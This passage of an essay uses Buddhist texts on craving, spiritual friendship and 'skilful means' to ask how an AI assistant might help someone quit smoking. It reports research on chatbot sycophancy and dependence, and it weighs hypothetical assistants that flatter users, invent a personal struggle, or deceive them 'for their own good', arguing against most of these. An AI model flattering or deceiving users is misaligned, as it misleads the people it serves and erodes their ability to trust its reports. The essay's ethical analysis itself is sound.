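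Pure Land Buddhism poses a more serious challenge to self-reliance. Its followers trust in Amitābha (Amida in Japanese), a buddha who vowed to bring those who call on him to a land where they will reach awakening. The Japanese teacher Shinran (1173–1263) held that people cannot free themselves by their own efforts ("self-power") and must rely on Amida's power ("other-power"). He taught that even their trust in Amida is Amida's gift, which makes it hard to treat that trust as prior consent. His view is probably the closest Buddhist precedent for changing people from outside.

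Shinran's view would still give an AI company little authority, because he attributed the power to free people from craving to Amida, not to whoever has the most effective means of influence. He wouldn't even call people his disciples, because he thought Amida had brought them to the practice. Pure Land teaching is also compatible with part of the constitutive reading. Shinran denied that wisdom has to come from a person's own effort, but the awakening he hoped for still included wisdom.

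### What a guide can still do

Except for the Pure Land texts, these texts rule out doing the work of liberation for someone else, but they allow a great deal of help. The simplest kind is instruction. The accountant's directions include a village and a town, so a traveller who never sees them can tell he has gone the wrong way. Ruth's assistant could likewise tell her what to expect in the first week without cigarettes, and what it might mean if the urges haven't eased by the fourth week.

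It could also help to arrange the conditions in which Ruth trains. The monks in MN 107 are supposed to free themselves, but they still rely on a lot of outside structure, including changes to how they eat, when they sleep and where they sit. Ruth might agree to keep her phone out of the bedroom and cigarettes out of the house.

MN 107 also provides a basis for feedback, because the Buddha gives each new instruction only when the monk has managed the one before. An assistant could do more than the accountant, who gives his directions once and stays where he is. If Ruth had asked it to, it could tell her on Wednesday that she had ordered cigarettes after each of her last three late shifts, and leave her to decide what to do.

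If the assistant blocked every cigarette order and hid every picture of a cigarette, Ruth might stop smoking without learning anything about craving. That would be fine if she only wanted healthier lungs, but if she also wanted to understand the craving, the assistant would have to leave her some urges to observe and accept that she might sometimes give in.

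## Could an AI be a spiritual friend?

An assistant that gives Ruth directions and feedback acts as an instructor. Buddhist texts also describe a closer kind of helper, the spiritual friend (kalyāṇamitta), a companion or teacher whose example and advice help a person practise. Whether software can fill this role matters because people let a friend influence their desires more than they would let a stranger.

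### What a spiritual friend does

In Saṃyutta Nikāya 45.2, translated in Dhamma.gift's *Half the Holy Life*, Ānanda tells the Buddha that good friendship is half of the holy life. The Buddha replies that it is the whole of it, because a monk with a good friend can expect to develop the eightfold path. According to the ancient commentary, Ānanda had given half the credit to friends and half to the monk's own effort. The commentator objects that the two can't be separated, just as nobody can say how much of a child comes from each parent. This is compatible with the Buddha only showing the way, since the monk still has to do the work himself, even if he might not do it without the friend.

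Two discourses list a friend's qualities. In AN 7.36, translated in Dhamma.gift's *A Friend (1)*, a friend gives what is hard to give, does what is hard to do and patiently endures what is hard to endure. He tells you his secrets and keeps yours, stays with you in trouble and does not despise you. In Pure Dhamma's *AN 7.37 A Friend (2nd)*, friends are likable, agreeable, respected and admired. They admonish you and accept admonishment, talk about deep matters and don't urge you to do bad things. The Buddha advises keeping company with such friends even if they send you away.

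Neither list mentions awakening. *(Piya) Mitta Sutta 1* (Tan, 2007) notes that an early commentary distinguishes householder friends from renunciant friends, and that the householder friend it describes has much the same qualities as the friend who gives what is hard to give. So a friend need not be a monk, let alone an arahant.

Sujato's *Ud 4.1 Meghiyasutta* shows the Buddha acting as a spiritual friend to his attendant, Meghiya, who asks to go and meditate in a lovely mango grove. The Buddha twice asks him to wait until another monk arrives, since the two of them are alone, but lets him go when he asks a third time. In the grove, sensual, malicious and cruel thoughts beset Meghiya, and he returns by late afternoon. The Buddha then names five things that help an unready mind to ripen. The first is good friends, and someone who has them can expect to acquire the other four, which are ethical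 conduct, helpful conversation, energy and wisdom.

The Buddha gave Meghiya his opinion, let him ignore it, and was still there when Meghiya returned. An assistant could treat Imran the same way on a Friday night.

A good friend also aims to become less necessary. In Dhamma.gift's *The Book of the Fives*, the Buddha describes a nurse whose infant charge has put a pebble in his mouth. She hooks it out with her finger, even if she draws blood, but she stops worrying about him once he has grown up and has enough sense. In an older translation of the same discourse, the Buddha says he watches over a monk only until the monk is "self-warded". The nurse's use of force doesn't justify an assistant treating Colin as an infant, since he is an adult who never asked anyone to train him.

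These texts suggest four tests for an assistant: whether it sets an example, corrects people, is patient, and has any stake in people's continuing to need it.

### Buddhist chatbots and robot monks

Some Buddhists already consult AI. A research group led by Seiji Kumagai, a Kyoto University professor, and Toshikazu Furuya announced BuddhaBot in 2021. According to Kyoto University's *Launch of BuddhaBot (Buddhist Dialogue AI) for Buddhist Communities Overseas Use* (2025), the first version drew on early scriptures and did not generate text. BuddhaBot-Plus, announced in 2023, adds interpretations written by ChatGPT. The group did not release it to the public because no Buddhist community had officially requested it. Then Bhutan's Central Monastic Body asked for a version for its monks. Between 100 and 200 monks were to test it first, and The Japan Times (2025) reported that all the country's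 monks would have access by March 2027 at the earliest.

Kyodo describes a Bhutanese monastic official, Choten Dorji, asking BuddhaBot how to stop feeling jealous. BuddhaBot replied that jealousy would cause suffering, and recommended the teachings of the Dhammapada, purification of mind and compassion. Dorji told Kyodo that BuddhaBot "is truthful and never lies." Kyoto University also considers that training on original scriptures has solved the problem of uncertain sources. At most, this ensures that the quotations are genuine. ChatGPT supplies the interpretation and could attach a mistaken explanation to a genuine verse.

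Jiji Press' *Japanese Group Develops Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports that the group put BuddhaBot-Plus into a robot, Buddharoid, after feedback from Bhutan suggested that a physical form would matter in religious settings. Buddharoid is about 130 centimetres tall, wears a monk's work clothes and can press its palms together. At its unveiling in February 2026, a young journalist confessed to worrying too much, and the robot's advice was to "let go of the thought itself", according to The Star's *University unveils AI-powered Buddhist monk robot* (2026). The group has not put Buddharoid on sale. Kumagai wants to use it alongside monks before discussing how far it should assist or replace them.

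In Beijing, a temple's robot monk, Xian'er, began as a way to attract visitors. Some young practitioners now talk and even practise with Xian'er virtually, according to Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*

Hindu and self-help teachers have chatbots too. *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne in August, describes several of them. The Indian guru Sadhguru has an app that answers questions from a database of his teachings, and "Digital Deepak" draws on decades of talks and writings by Deepak Chopra. On GitaGPT, avatars of the god Krishna give advice based on the Bhagavad Gita. GitaGPT's founder, Vikas Sahu, trusts it because he regards the text as the word of God, and he asks how Krishna could mislead anyone. But Liz Bucar, a professor of religion, says a sacred text needs a community to interpret it.

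### Setting an example

An AI spiritual friend is worst at setting an example. Ruth's assistant has never wanted a cigarette, so its abstinence can't encourage her to think "Then why not me?", as the monk in AN 4.159 does about a liberated monk. In the December 2026 essay *What AI Can't Know*, Crockett lists the lack of "fleshly temptations" among the things that make AI appealing as a moral guide. This lack may be an advantage in an adviser, since the assistant won't be led by its own craving to suggest a smoking break.

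The assistant could tell Ruth about people who quit after several failed attempts, and their example might help her a good deal. If it invented a struggle of its own to seem more like a friend, it would be deceiving her.

### Saying unwelcome things

Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, meaning that they agree with and flatter their users, partly because developers train them on users' approval. They do this even though correcting someone seems easier for a machine, which has no friendship to lose and no fear of awkwardness. Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of theology, told the Associated Press that someone who wants to grow needs "a teacher who can disagree with you and challenge you".

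In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than the humans did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. The researchers also ran two preregistered experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, comparing sycophantic with non-sycophantic responses. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

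The experiments concerned quarrels, not cravings, and newer models may behave differently. But the same pattern would be bad for someone trying to quit smoking. If Imran says he has earned a cigarette after a horrible week, a flattering assistant will agree, and he may like it better for agreeing. His ratings would then be a poor guide to whether it was a good friend. The experiments also give some grounds for optimism, since the researchers were able to produce a chatbot that did not flatter people.

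A friend in AN 7.37 accepts admonishment as well as giving it. A chatbot that apologises at once may only be giving way, even if it seems to accept admonishment unusually well. This happens if the assistant points out that Ruth orders cigarettes after late shifts, then withdraws the remark when she snaps that it is nonsense, even though her order history supports it.

Bluntness is not always a virtue either. Kripa Vaidyanathan, a yoga instructor in Chennai, told the Associated Press that she had arranged for her sister to meet a well-known guru after the sister's daughter died in a car crash. He said the death was the work of karma and an opportunity to connect with her inner nature. Vaidyanathan called this cruel, and the family found it easier to turn to ChatGPT, which did not judge them. The guru was willing to say something unwelcome, but the chatbot's gentleness probably served this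 family better. The same gentleness might be less useful to Imran.

### Patience and secrets

An assistant's greatest strength is its patience. Ruth can talk to it at three in the morning about her ninth lapse, and it will answer as politely as it did after the first. Kumagai hopes that people will tell a robot the worries they find hard to share with others, and a smoker ashamed of another failed attempt to quit could well prefer this to phoning her brother.

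The friend in AN 7.36, though, endures what is hard to endure. As far as anyone can tell, an assistant gives up nothing by listening, whereas a brother who answers at three in the morning gives up his sleep. This may not matter for Ruth's craving, because she needs somebody to stay calm and the assistant does. It matters more if it helps her to know that someone thinks she is worth the trouble. Herzfeld makes a similar point about affirmation from a chatbot: "There's no one on the other side."

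Secrets are a more practical difficulty. The assistant has none to tell in return, and whether Ruth's stay private depends on the company that stores her conversations. A record of when someone's willpower fails would be valuable to anyone selling cigarettes. Kyoto University's own announcement lists leaks of personal information among ChatGPT's problems.

### Becoming less needed

A program may have no stake in whether Ruth keeps using it, but its owner may. Human teachers can also have a stake in keeping their students. Sahu complains that many gurus want your money, while he offers GitaGPT free and earns his living building websites. If a spiritual friend should have no such stake, a free chatbot run as a sideline could do better than an expensive guru.

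People can still come to depend on an adviser who gains nothing from their dependence. Vaidyanathan's family eventually found a compassionate guru, but she noted that even he has limited time, whereas AI is "accessible anytime". Pupils have a reason to manage without a guru when his time is limited, but a chatbot is always available unless its designers limit access.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), reports what is probably the largest early trial of emotional dependence on chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence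 compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but tended to be associated with less emotional dependence than open-ended ones.

Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so heavy use may not be the cause, and lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The result on personal conversations is also a reason not to assume that intimate topics make people dependent. A sensible designer would watch how much Ruth relies on the assistant and would not treat frequent use as a sign of success.

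Meghiya's story complicates this, because he left his friend too early. An assistant that cut Ruth off after 30 days to prevent dependence could be abandoning her in trouble, which AN 7.36 rules out. It would do better to remain available if she relapses but check in less often as she improves, since continued frequent check-ins might replace her craving for cigarettes with a craving for reassurance.

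### Books have not practised either

An obvious reply to doubts about AI is that books such as the Dhammapada and recordings of guided meditations have helped people, even though neither a book nor a recording has ever practised. If Ruth can learn to watch an urge from a recording, it seems arbitrary to say that she can't learn it from a chatbot.

This reply succeeds for instruction, because the instructions only need to be sound, and a chatbot can draw on the experience of practitioners much as an author does. The comparison in DN 12 with a man who weeds someone else's field doesn't apply either, because a book has no field of its own to neglect, and presumably a chatbot doesn't either.

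But the comparison does not make the chatbot a friend, since few people would call a book a friend except as a figure of speech. A chatbot also differs from a book, which gives every reader the same words, chosen in advance. If Imran wants to hear that one cigarette won't hurt, he can skip a chapter of a book on quitting, but he can't get the author to rewrite it. A chatbot composes a new answer each time and may adjust it to please him. Like a friend, it also has to decide when to press a point and when to leave him alone, and having read a great deal about craving does not guarantee that it will decide well.

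A recorded talk therefore has one advantage over a more capable assistant, because it can't become more flattering the longer Imran listens.

### Friend or skilful means?

Travagnin asks whether Buddhists should regard AI as a spiritual friend or as skilful means (upāya), a method for reaching a goal. She cites two thinkers who favour the first view. Masahiro Mori, a Japanese roboticist, holds that buddha-nature, roughly the potential for awakening, pervades everything, including AI. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that "spiritual robots" could effectively replace humans in religious roles, insofar as people imagine them as purified of humanness.

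If buddha-nature pervades everything, as Mori argues, it pervades the packet of cigarettes as well as the robot, so his argument doesn't help Ruth decide whether to follow the robot's guidance or her craving. Geraci's argument is more useful because it explains why people might trust a robot. Bucar similarly observes that scandals among clergy lead people to see chatbots as less biased and less likely to do bad things. But a robot that people trust for this reason may not be a good guide. And if a spiritual friend is also meant to show that someone with ordinary cravings can overcome them, being purified of humanness is a disadvantage.

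Crockett takes the opposite view, arguing that ethical wisdom is embodied and relational and that nobody can program compassion. The essay opens with Crockett's memory of lying in the grass with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax a few days before Halifax had heart surgery, and Crockett remarks that "you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot." The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda, quoted in *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI* (Anis, 2026), says AI may help with information, training and insight but can't "transmit spirituality".

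Crockett is surely right that Halifax's company had a value that a digital avatar of her would lack. But a spiritual friend may not need a body. Travagnin points out that Buddhists already have non-physical friends and mentors in bodhisattvas, beings who work for the awakening of others, and asks why anyone would prefer an AI. If a bodhisattva can be a friend without being physically present, then lacking a robot body like Buddharoid's does not disqualify a chatbot. However, devotees believe that a bodhisattva has practised for a very long time and cares what happens to them, and nobody has good grounds for believing either about today's chatbots.

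Skilful means is therefore the better description for now, though a well-designed assistant could do part of a friend's work. It can already be patient, and it could correct people if its makers accepted lower ratings from users. The texts don't require one friend to do everything. The Buddha told Meghiya about good friends in the plural, and a verse from DN 31, quoted in Access to Insight's *Admirable friendship*, lists four kinds, including one who gives good counsel and one who sympathises. Ruth's assistant could supply some of the counsel and, if she agreed, put her in touch with a local group of people who have stopped smoking.

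## Do Buddhist stories permit leading people by bait or deception?

Skilful means can be as innocent as choosing simpler words for a beginner. But some Buddhists have used the term to defend bait, and even what looks like lying, so a developer might cite their stories to justify tricking Colin out of smoking. The best-known story of bait is about the Buddha's half-brother, Nanda.

### Nanda and the 500 nymphs

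In the *Nanda Sutta* (Udāna 3.2), Nanda tells other monks that he can't keep up the holy life and is going home. When the Buddha sends for him and asks why, Nanda says that as he was leaving home, a beautiful Sakyan girl with half-combed hair glanced up and told him to hurry back, and he keeps remembering it.

The Buddha takes Nanda by the arm, and they vanish and reappear in the Heaven of the Thirty-three, where 500 dove-footed nymphs are waiting on Sakka, the ruler of the gods. The Buddha asks who is lovelier, the girl or the nymphs. Nanda replies that beside them she is like a burnt monkey with no ears or nose. The Buddha tells him to take joy and guarantees that he will get all 500. Nanda says that on those terms he will enjoy the holy life.

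When they return, the other monks hear about the bargain, and Nanda's companions call him a hired hand and a man who has been bought. Humiliated, he goes off to practise alone and soon becomes an arahant. The next morning he releases the Buddha from the promise. The Buddha replies that it had already lapsed when Nanda's mind stopped clinging.

Later writers explained how Nanda became a monk. In the Dhammapada commentary, translated in Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Story about the Elder Nanda*, the Buddha visits during Nanda's wedding celebrations, puts his alms bowl in Nanda's hands and walks out. Nanda is too reverent to ask him to take it back. He expects the Buddha to take it at the top of the stairs, then at the foot, then in the courtyard, and ends up following him to the monastery. There the Buddha asks whether he would like to become a monk, and Nanda says yes although he doesn't want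 to.

The monk and poet Aśvaghoṣa told a harsher version in his second-century poem *Saundarananda*. In Canto 5, Nanda tries to slip away home with the bowl, but the Buddha blocks his way. At the monastery, Nanda says he won't become a monk. The Buddha lectures him, comparing himself to a nurse who takes dirt out of an infant's mouth and to a doctor who restrains a patient to give him bitter medicine. Nanda then promises to do whatever the Buddha says, but Ānanda has to lead him away writhing, and shaves his head while he weeps.

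In her notes to Aśvaghoṣa's *Handsome Nanda*, the translator Linda Covill writes that the Buddha's side ignores Nanda's refusal. This leaves out Nanda's promise, although a promise is poor evidence of consent when he is struggling a moment later. In a gentler version, a sutra on Nanda's ordination published by the translation project 84000, Nanda hesitates and offers to remain a layman who makes donations. The Buddha openly argues with him, comparing the chance of being born human to the chance of a blind turtle putting its head through a yoke adrift on the ocean. Buddhist storytellers evidently disagreed about how much pressure the Buddha had used.

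### How the bait works

Aśvaghoṣa describes the method in *Canto 10*, where the Buddha wants "to fight passion with passion". On the way to heaven, the Buddha shows Nanda a one-eyed monkey and asks whether she or Nanda's wife is lovelier. Nanda smirks. After seeing the nymphs, he says that his wife falls as far short of them as the monkey does of his wife, and that he has lost interest in his wife. Aśvaghoṣa compares the Buddha to a man who makes dirty clothes dirtier with soda ash in order to clean them. He adds the general principle that a strong stimulus drowns out a weak one, as a loud noise does a quiet one.

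The Buddha then tells Nanda that practice is the only way to win these women, and that force, service, gifts and good looks will not work. So the desire that was pulling him out of the monastery has given way to a stronger one that keeps him there.

The stronger desire then has to go as well, and the versions differ on how this happens. In Ud 3.2, the turning point is shame. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Ven. Nanda*, a retelling based on the commentaries, adds that the Buddha had told the monks to mock Nanda, which makes the shame part of the plan. In Aśvaghoṣa's *Canto 11*, Ānanda reasons with Nanda instead. He asks permission to raise a doubt, then asks whether Nanda is really practising to earn nymphs, and can tell the answer from his face. He compares Nanda to someone who carries a heavy rock on his shoulder so that he can sit on it, and to a ram that backs away only in order to charge. He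 adds that heaven doesn't last, and that people who earn a place there are like prisoners on bail, who enjoy the comforts of home and then have to go back.

It seems to matter that the bait came before the argument. Earlier in the poem another monk had lectured Nanda without success, but by the time Ānanda criticised him, the bait had him practising every day. If Ānanda's argument had failed, though, Nanda would have been left with a stronger craving than the one he started with. An app that got Imran off cigarettes by hooking him on a game would have copied only the first half of the method, and its owner might be reluctant to attempt the second half, which is to argue him out of the new craving.

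### What Nanda agreed to

Nanda agreed to practise in return for nymphs, but he did not agree to stop wanting them, which was the Buddha's aim. Ruth's case is different because she asked for help with the craving itself. Suppose Colin gave up cigarettes for six months to win a box of expensive cigars, and by the end had no taste for tobacco. He would have done what he agreed to do, but the prize would be worthless to him. If the organisers had planned this, he could fairly complain that they had never told him the purpose of the contest.

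Whether the Buddha deceived Nanda is less clear. His guarantee may well have been true, since in these stories good conduct leads to rebirth in heaven, and Ānanda remarks that Nanda has won and lost such nymphs a hundred times in past lives. But Cheung (2015), in *Ethical Implications of Upāya-Kauśalya*, counts withholding information and causing a temporary false belief as deception. By that standard the Buddha probably did deceive Nanda, who thought the nymphs were the goal of his practice.

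The Dhammapada commentary ends the episode with a tale that openly shows the use of bait. A merchant's donkey falls for a female and refuses to move, so the merchant promises to bring him home a mate like her. The donkey sets off at once, and they get home. A few days later he asks about the promise. The merchant does not break his word. He says he will bring the mate but will provide only enough food for one donkey, however many foals there are, and the donkey loses his desire. The Buddha then explains that in that life Nanda was the donkey and he himself was the merchant.

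Covill (2005), in *Apsarases*, finds that the Buddhist tradition was uneasy about the nymphs and usually defended the Buddha by comparing him to a doctor, who may make symptoms worse to purge them. The comparison helps explain why the Buddha would inflame a desire he wanted to remove. It does less to justify not telling Nanda about that aim, because a patient normally knows he is taking medicine, whereas Nanda thought he was earning a reward.

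Nanda later released the Buddha from his promise, which the Buddha told him was unnecessary, but this did not give permission for the earlier use of the bowl or the bait. Verses attributed to Nanda rejoice that the Buddha, "skilled in means", had liberated him, and his gratitude is some evidence that he was better off. But approval that comes only after a change in someone's desires is weak support for the change, since a thorough enough manipulation would produce it too. Nor could Nanda speak for his wife, who lost her husband during the wedding celebrations and was not part of any bargain. Covill's mother asked, "Why couldn't the Buddha just leave them alone?" when she read the translation.

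### The burning house

The *Lotus Sūtra* goes further than bait. It is a scripture of Mahāyāna Buddhism, the movement that came to dominate East Asia. In it, a leading disciple, Śāriputra, asks why the Buddha has so often taught three paths if there is really only one. The Buddha answers with a parable, which Reeves (2026) retells in *The Parable of the Vehicles*.

A rich man's house, which has only one narrow gate, catches fire while his many children are playing inside. He shouts at them to get out, but they are too absorbed in their games to listen. He thinks of carrying them out by force but realises that this won't work either. So he tells them that there are carriages outside the gate, drawn by goats, deer and oxen, which they can have if they come quickly. The children rush out and ask for their carriages. He gives each of them a much bigger and finer one, drawn by a great white ox.

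The father stands for the Buddha, the fire for ageing, death and other suffering, and the promised carriages for the three paths. According to the sutra, the father has told no lie. Cheung thinks the father has a fair defence, since the children did get carriages. But the *Lotus Sūtra* also denies that a physician lied, and his conduct is harder to excuse. His children have swallowed poison, and some are too confused to take his antidote. He leaves it with them, goes away and sends a messenger to tell them he is dead. The shock brings them to their senses, they take the medicine, and he comes home. Cheung points out that the physician clearly ordered someone to lie.

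An early discourse, MN 58, seems to leave no room for such a lie. In Pure Dhamma's *MN 58 With Prince Abhaya*, a rival teacher sends the prince to refute the Buddha by asking whether he would ever say something that others disliked. The prince has a baby boy in his lap, and the Buddha asks what he would do if the child put a stick or a stone in his mouth. Like the nurse with the pebble, the prince would get it out even if he drew blood, out of compassion for the boy.

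The Buddha then sorts speech by whether it is true, whether it is beneficial and whether people like hearing it. He says only what is both true and beneficial, at the right time, whether or not it is welcome. These three criteria give eight combinations, but the Buddha lists only six, leaving out the two in which a falsehood would do good. Thānissaro, in *Abhaya Rāja-kumāra Sutta*, remarks that this possibility is "not even entertained".

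The Buddha may have thought that falsehoods never do any good, or he may not have been asked. In MN 58, compassion for a helpless child justifies telling a painful truth, while in the *Lotus Sūtra* it also justifies a father luring his children out of a burning house by promising them different carts from the ones he gives them.

MN 58 covers what the Buddha says but not what he lets people believe. Cheung gives the example of Kisā Gotamī, who carries her dead child around asking for medicine. The Buddha tells her to fetch a mustard seed from a house where nobody has ever died. She goes from door to door until she understands that every family has lost someone. An instruction can't be false, but the Buddha evidently meant her to think that the errand was possible. Nanda's guarantee may pass the test in MN 58 for a similar reason, if it was true but incomplete. An assistant could likewise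 mislead Colin without telling him anything false, by choosing what to show him.

Still, Kisā Gotamī's errand is the easiest of these cases to defend, because she had asked for help and the trick worked only by leading her to discover the truth for herself.

### Are adults like the children in the house?

Keown (1998), in *Paternalism in the Lotus Sūtra*, resists the kind of thinking that would justify tricking Colin as a kindness if he is like a child playing in a burning house. He draws on an approach to medical ethics that balances four principles, including beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. He suggests that Buddhist sources that make skilful means an ethical rule are paternalist in so far as they give beneficence too much weight against autonomy.

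Goodman (2011), in *Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra*, argues that the sutra's examples look like weak paternalism because small children and people confused by poison can't judge for themselves. But its real-world applications would today count as strong paternalism, because they concern normal adults. Goodman explains that Mahāyāna Buddhists consider ordinary people so irrational that they are relevantly similar to the insane. On this view, hardly anyone makes competent choices that strong paternalism could override. One verse translation, quoted in 500 Yojanas' *Variations to Puzzle Over*, has the children amusing themselves with their toys "as fools do".

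Kant's opposition to paternalism, by contrast, depends on an obligation to see other people as rational. Goodman thinks recent psychology supports the sutra's picture of people and makes Kant's less plausible.

This argument seems too quick. Evidence that people are often irrational, for example about distant risks, is a reason to describe the risks to Colin more vividly, or to ask whether he would like a day to reconsider. The poisoned children couldn't see the point of the antidote, but this evidence doesn't show that Colin can't follow an argument about his lungs. And if ordinary people are nearly insane, so are most of those who would deceive them for their own good. Goodman accepts a version of this limit. He concludes that politicians are not qualified to wield such power, though some spiritual teachers may be permitted to deceive their students.

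Cheung is more willing to let ordinary people use skilful means, provided they learn how to help and whom they are helping. An Italian charity in Zambia in the 1970s lacked both kinds of knowledge. It taught local people to grow tomatoes, but hippos, which the locals already knew about, ate the crop overnight. The American Zen teacher Bernie Glassman did better by asking homeless people what they needed. They cared less about jobs than about childcare and a way to get letters and phone calls.

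Cheung also considers a friend who smokes, keeps putting off quitting, and has fallen for a non-smoker. The question is whether you should hint that the non-smoker won't date smokers, when you don't know that it's true. Cheung classes the hint as strong paternalism, since the friend is a rational adult, but concludes that whether to give it depends on your assessment of her. That seems too lenient. One of Cheung's own questions is whether the deception is necessary, and here you could find out what the non-smoker thinks about smoking. The lie would also give your friend a false idea of someone she may be about to date.

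A more tempting kind of lie exaggerates what practice can achieve. Love of All Wisdom's *of noble lies and skill in means* (2009) asks whether a teacher should promise a complete end to suffering if practice can only reduce it and people won't work hard for so little. The post likens this promise to Plato's "noble lie" and prefers that phrase to "skill in means" because it is clearer about what is involved. Ruth's assistant could similarly assure her that all urges disappear within three weeks. This might get her through the first two weeks, but if she still had urges in the fourth, she might conclude that she had failed.

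### Would an AI developer qualify?

If some teachers may deceive people but politicians may not, we need to know what qualifies a teacher to do so. Plausibly, the teacher must know the person, act without self-interest and be accountable.

An AI developer might come closest to matching the Buddha and the father in what it knows. The Buddha could read Nanda's mind, and the father knew which toys his children wanted. Colin's assistant has his orders and years of his messages, which may show more about his habits than his doctor knows. But they might not show that his cigarette breaks are the only time he talks to a colleague he is fond of. The developer knows still less, because it sets a policy for millions of users and never meets Colin. A policy that allowed benevolent lies would leave the assistant to choose the lie, in conversations that probably nobody at the company would read.

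The developer would also need to know that the trick works. Reeves lists effectiveness among the marks of skilful means and observes that the *Lotus Sūtra* contains no examples of skilful methods that fail. Unlike a storyteller, who chooses the outcome, a developer finds out whether the trick works after using it on real people.

Self-interest is a more obvious obstacle. Reeves insists that skilful means are for someone else's sake, and that an expedient meant mainly for one's own benefit doesn't count. A company that profits from Colin's use of its assistant has its own reasons to prefer some baits to others, so its position is more like the merchant's than the father's. Spiritual teachers can be self-interested too. Cheung mentions the Tibetan teacher Chögyam Trungpa, who had two students forcibly stripped, and notes that someone could defend even this as skilful means. Being a spiritual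 teacher is therefore not enough to qualify someone, and Goodman's permission for "some" teachers depends heavily on who decides which ones.

Nanda's story does better on accountability than one might expect. The other monks knew about his bargain, so Ānanda could question him about it. In the Dhammapada commentary, the Buddha also had his young son, Rāhula, ordained a few days after Nanda. The boy's grandfather, the king, could see what had happened and so could object. He was distressed and asked that monks never again ordain a youth without his parents' permission, and the Buddha agreed.

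Colin can't object to a trick he never hears about. Cheung notes that in the Buddhist cases the helper's intention becomes known after the help has arrived, and a developer could copy this by telling Colin afterwards. But the developer would be telling many other users too, and once they learned that the assistant lies to them for their own good, they would have reason to doubt it when it told them the truth about smoking.

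These objections to deception do not rule out bait that an assistant offers openly. It could tell Imran that it hopes running will come to matter more to him than cigarettes, and suggest that he enter a race if he gets through a month without smoking. The plan might still work even though he knows about it. Nanda kept practising after Ānanda exposed his motive, and only then began to make real progress.

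## Is non-attachment a fitting goal for people who have not renounced anything?

Buddhist texts distinguish renunciants, the monks and nuns who have given up family, work and property, from householders, the lay followers who have not. Nanda had already left his home and his marriage when the Buddha changed what he wanted. Ruth, Colin and Imran have jobs, families and rent to pay, and none of them plans to join a monastery. Renunciants have chosen a life built around non-attachment, which means being able to have, lose or go without something without clinging to it. It is less obvious that anyone should set this goal for householders, and the Buddha often gave them other advice.

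### Advice for people with money

In AN 8.54, *To Dīghajāṇu*, a layman tells the Buddha that he and people like him enjoy sensual pleasures, live in homes crowded with spouses and children, wear garlands and scents, and handle gold and silver. He asks for a teaching that will make them happy in this life and in later ones.

The Buddha does not tell him to give up the scents. For happiness in this life, the Buddha advises him to be skilled and tireless at his work, guard his earnings against thieves, fire, floods, kings and "hateful heirs", spend time with good people and learn from them, and spend less than he earns. The Buddha criticises both the man who lives grandly on a small income and the rich man who lives so miserably that people expect him to starve. For happiness in later lives, he recommends conviction, virtue, generosity and discernment. Discernment here means insight into how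 things arise and pass away, which leads to the end of suffering, so even this worldly advice ends close to the usual Buddhist goal.

In the *Sigalovada Sutta* (DN 31, Access to Insight), the Buddha advises a young householder to divide his wealth into four parts, then enjoy one, invest two in his business and save the last for misfortunes. In *Debtlessness* (AN 4.62), he tells his patron Anāthapiṇḍika that a householder can enjoy four kinds of bliss: having honestly earned wealth, using it, owing nothing to anyone, and being blameless in what he does, says and thinks. A closing verse says the other three are not worth a sixteenth of blamelessness.

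The Buddha treats money as a real good, though a minor one. A man who guards his property against hateful heirs can't be wholly indifferent to losing it. The Buddha asks him only to earn it honestly, share it and not ruin himself through drink, gambling or bad company. An assistant that helped Imran keep to a budget would be doing much the same thing as the Buddha did for Dīghajāṇu.

These discourses are fairly typical. Kelly (2011), in *The Buddha's Teachings to Lay People*, catalogued 390 discourses meant for lay people in the Pali canon and sorted them by goal. About 47% aim at happiness in this life or a good rebirth, and 35% at some stage of liberation. The rest have no clear goal. Kelly warns that the sorting was subjective. It also leans towards liberation, because he filed any discourse that promised several benefits under the highest one. Even so, 35% is a high share if liberation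 was only for monks.

### Too much for some, too little for others

In SN 55.53, from dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, the lay follower Dhammadinna and 500 companions ask the Buddha for instruction. He tells them to spend time now and then on his deep discourses about emptiness. Dhammadinna answers that this is not easy for people who live in homes crowded with children, and asks for something else. The Buddha then recommends firm confidence in himself, his teaching and his community, together with good conduct. When Dhammadinna says they already have these qualities, the Buddha congratulates him, because they are the marks of stream-entry, the first of four stages of awakening.

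An ancient commentator thought the Buddha deliberately set the group an "unbearable task" because they had asked as though they could manage anything. A note to the translation calls this explanation bizarre, since the Buddha is supposed to fit his teaching to his listeners. A simpler reading is that his first lesson was too hard for them, they told him so, and he changed it.

Anāthapiṇḍika had the opposite complaint. In *The Exhortation to Anāthapiṇḍika* (MN 143), he is dying in great pain and sends for the monk Sāriputta, who teaches him not to cling to his senses, his feelings, this world or the next. Anāthapiṇḍika weeps and says that in all his years of serving the Buddha and the monks, he has never heard a talk like this. When he learns that such talks are for renunciants, he asks Sāriputta to give them to lay people too, because some "are wasting away through not hearing" them.

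A note in dhamma.gift's *Majjhima Nikāya* defends the monks' practice of not teaching complete detachment to householders, saying it would not suit people who have to look after families, possessions and occupations. But Anālayo (2010), in *Teachings to Lay Disciples*, found that other householders did receive such teachings. One asked how to reach the final goal and heard eleven ways. In a Chinese parallel to MN 143, Sāriputta says only that he himself has not taught householders like this for a long time. Anālayo concludes that teachers did not withhold deeper teachings from lay people, but did not force them on anyone who showed no interest. Anāthapiṇḍika, the householder in MN 143, had mostly heard about giving, wealth and reputation, which seem to be the subjects that interested him.

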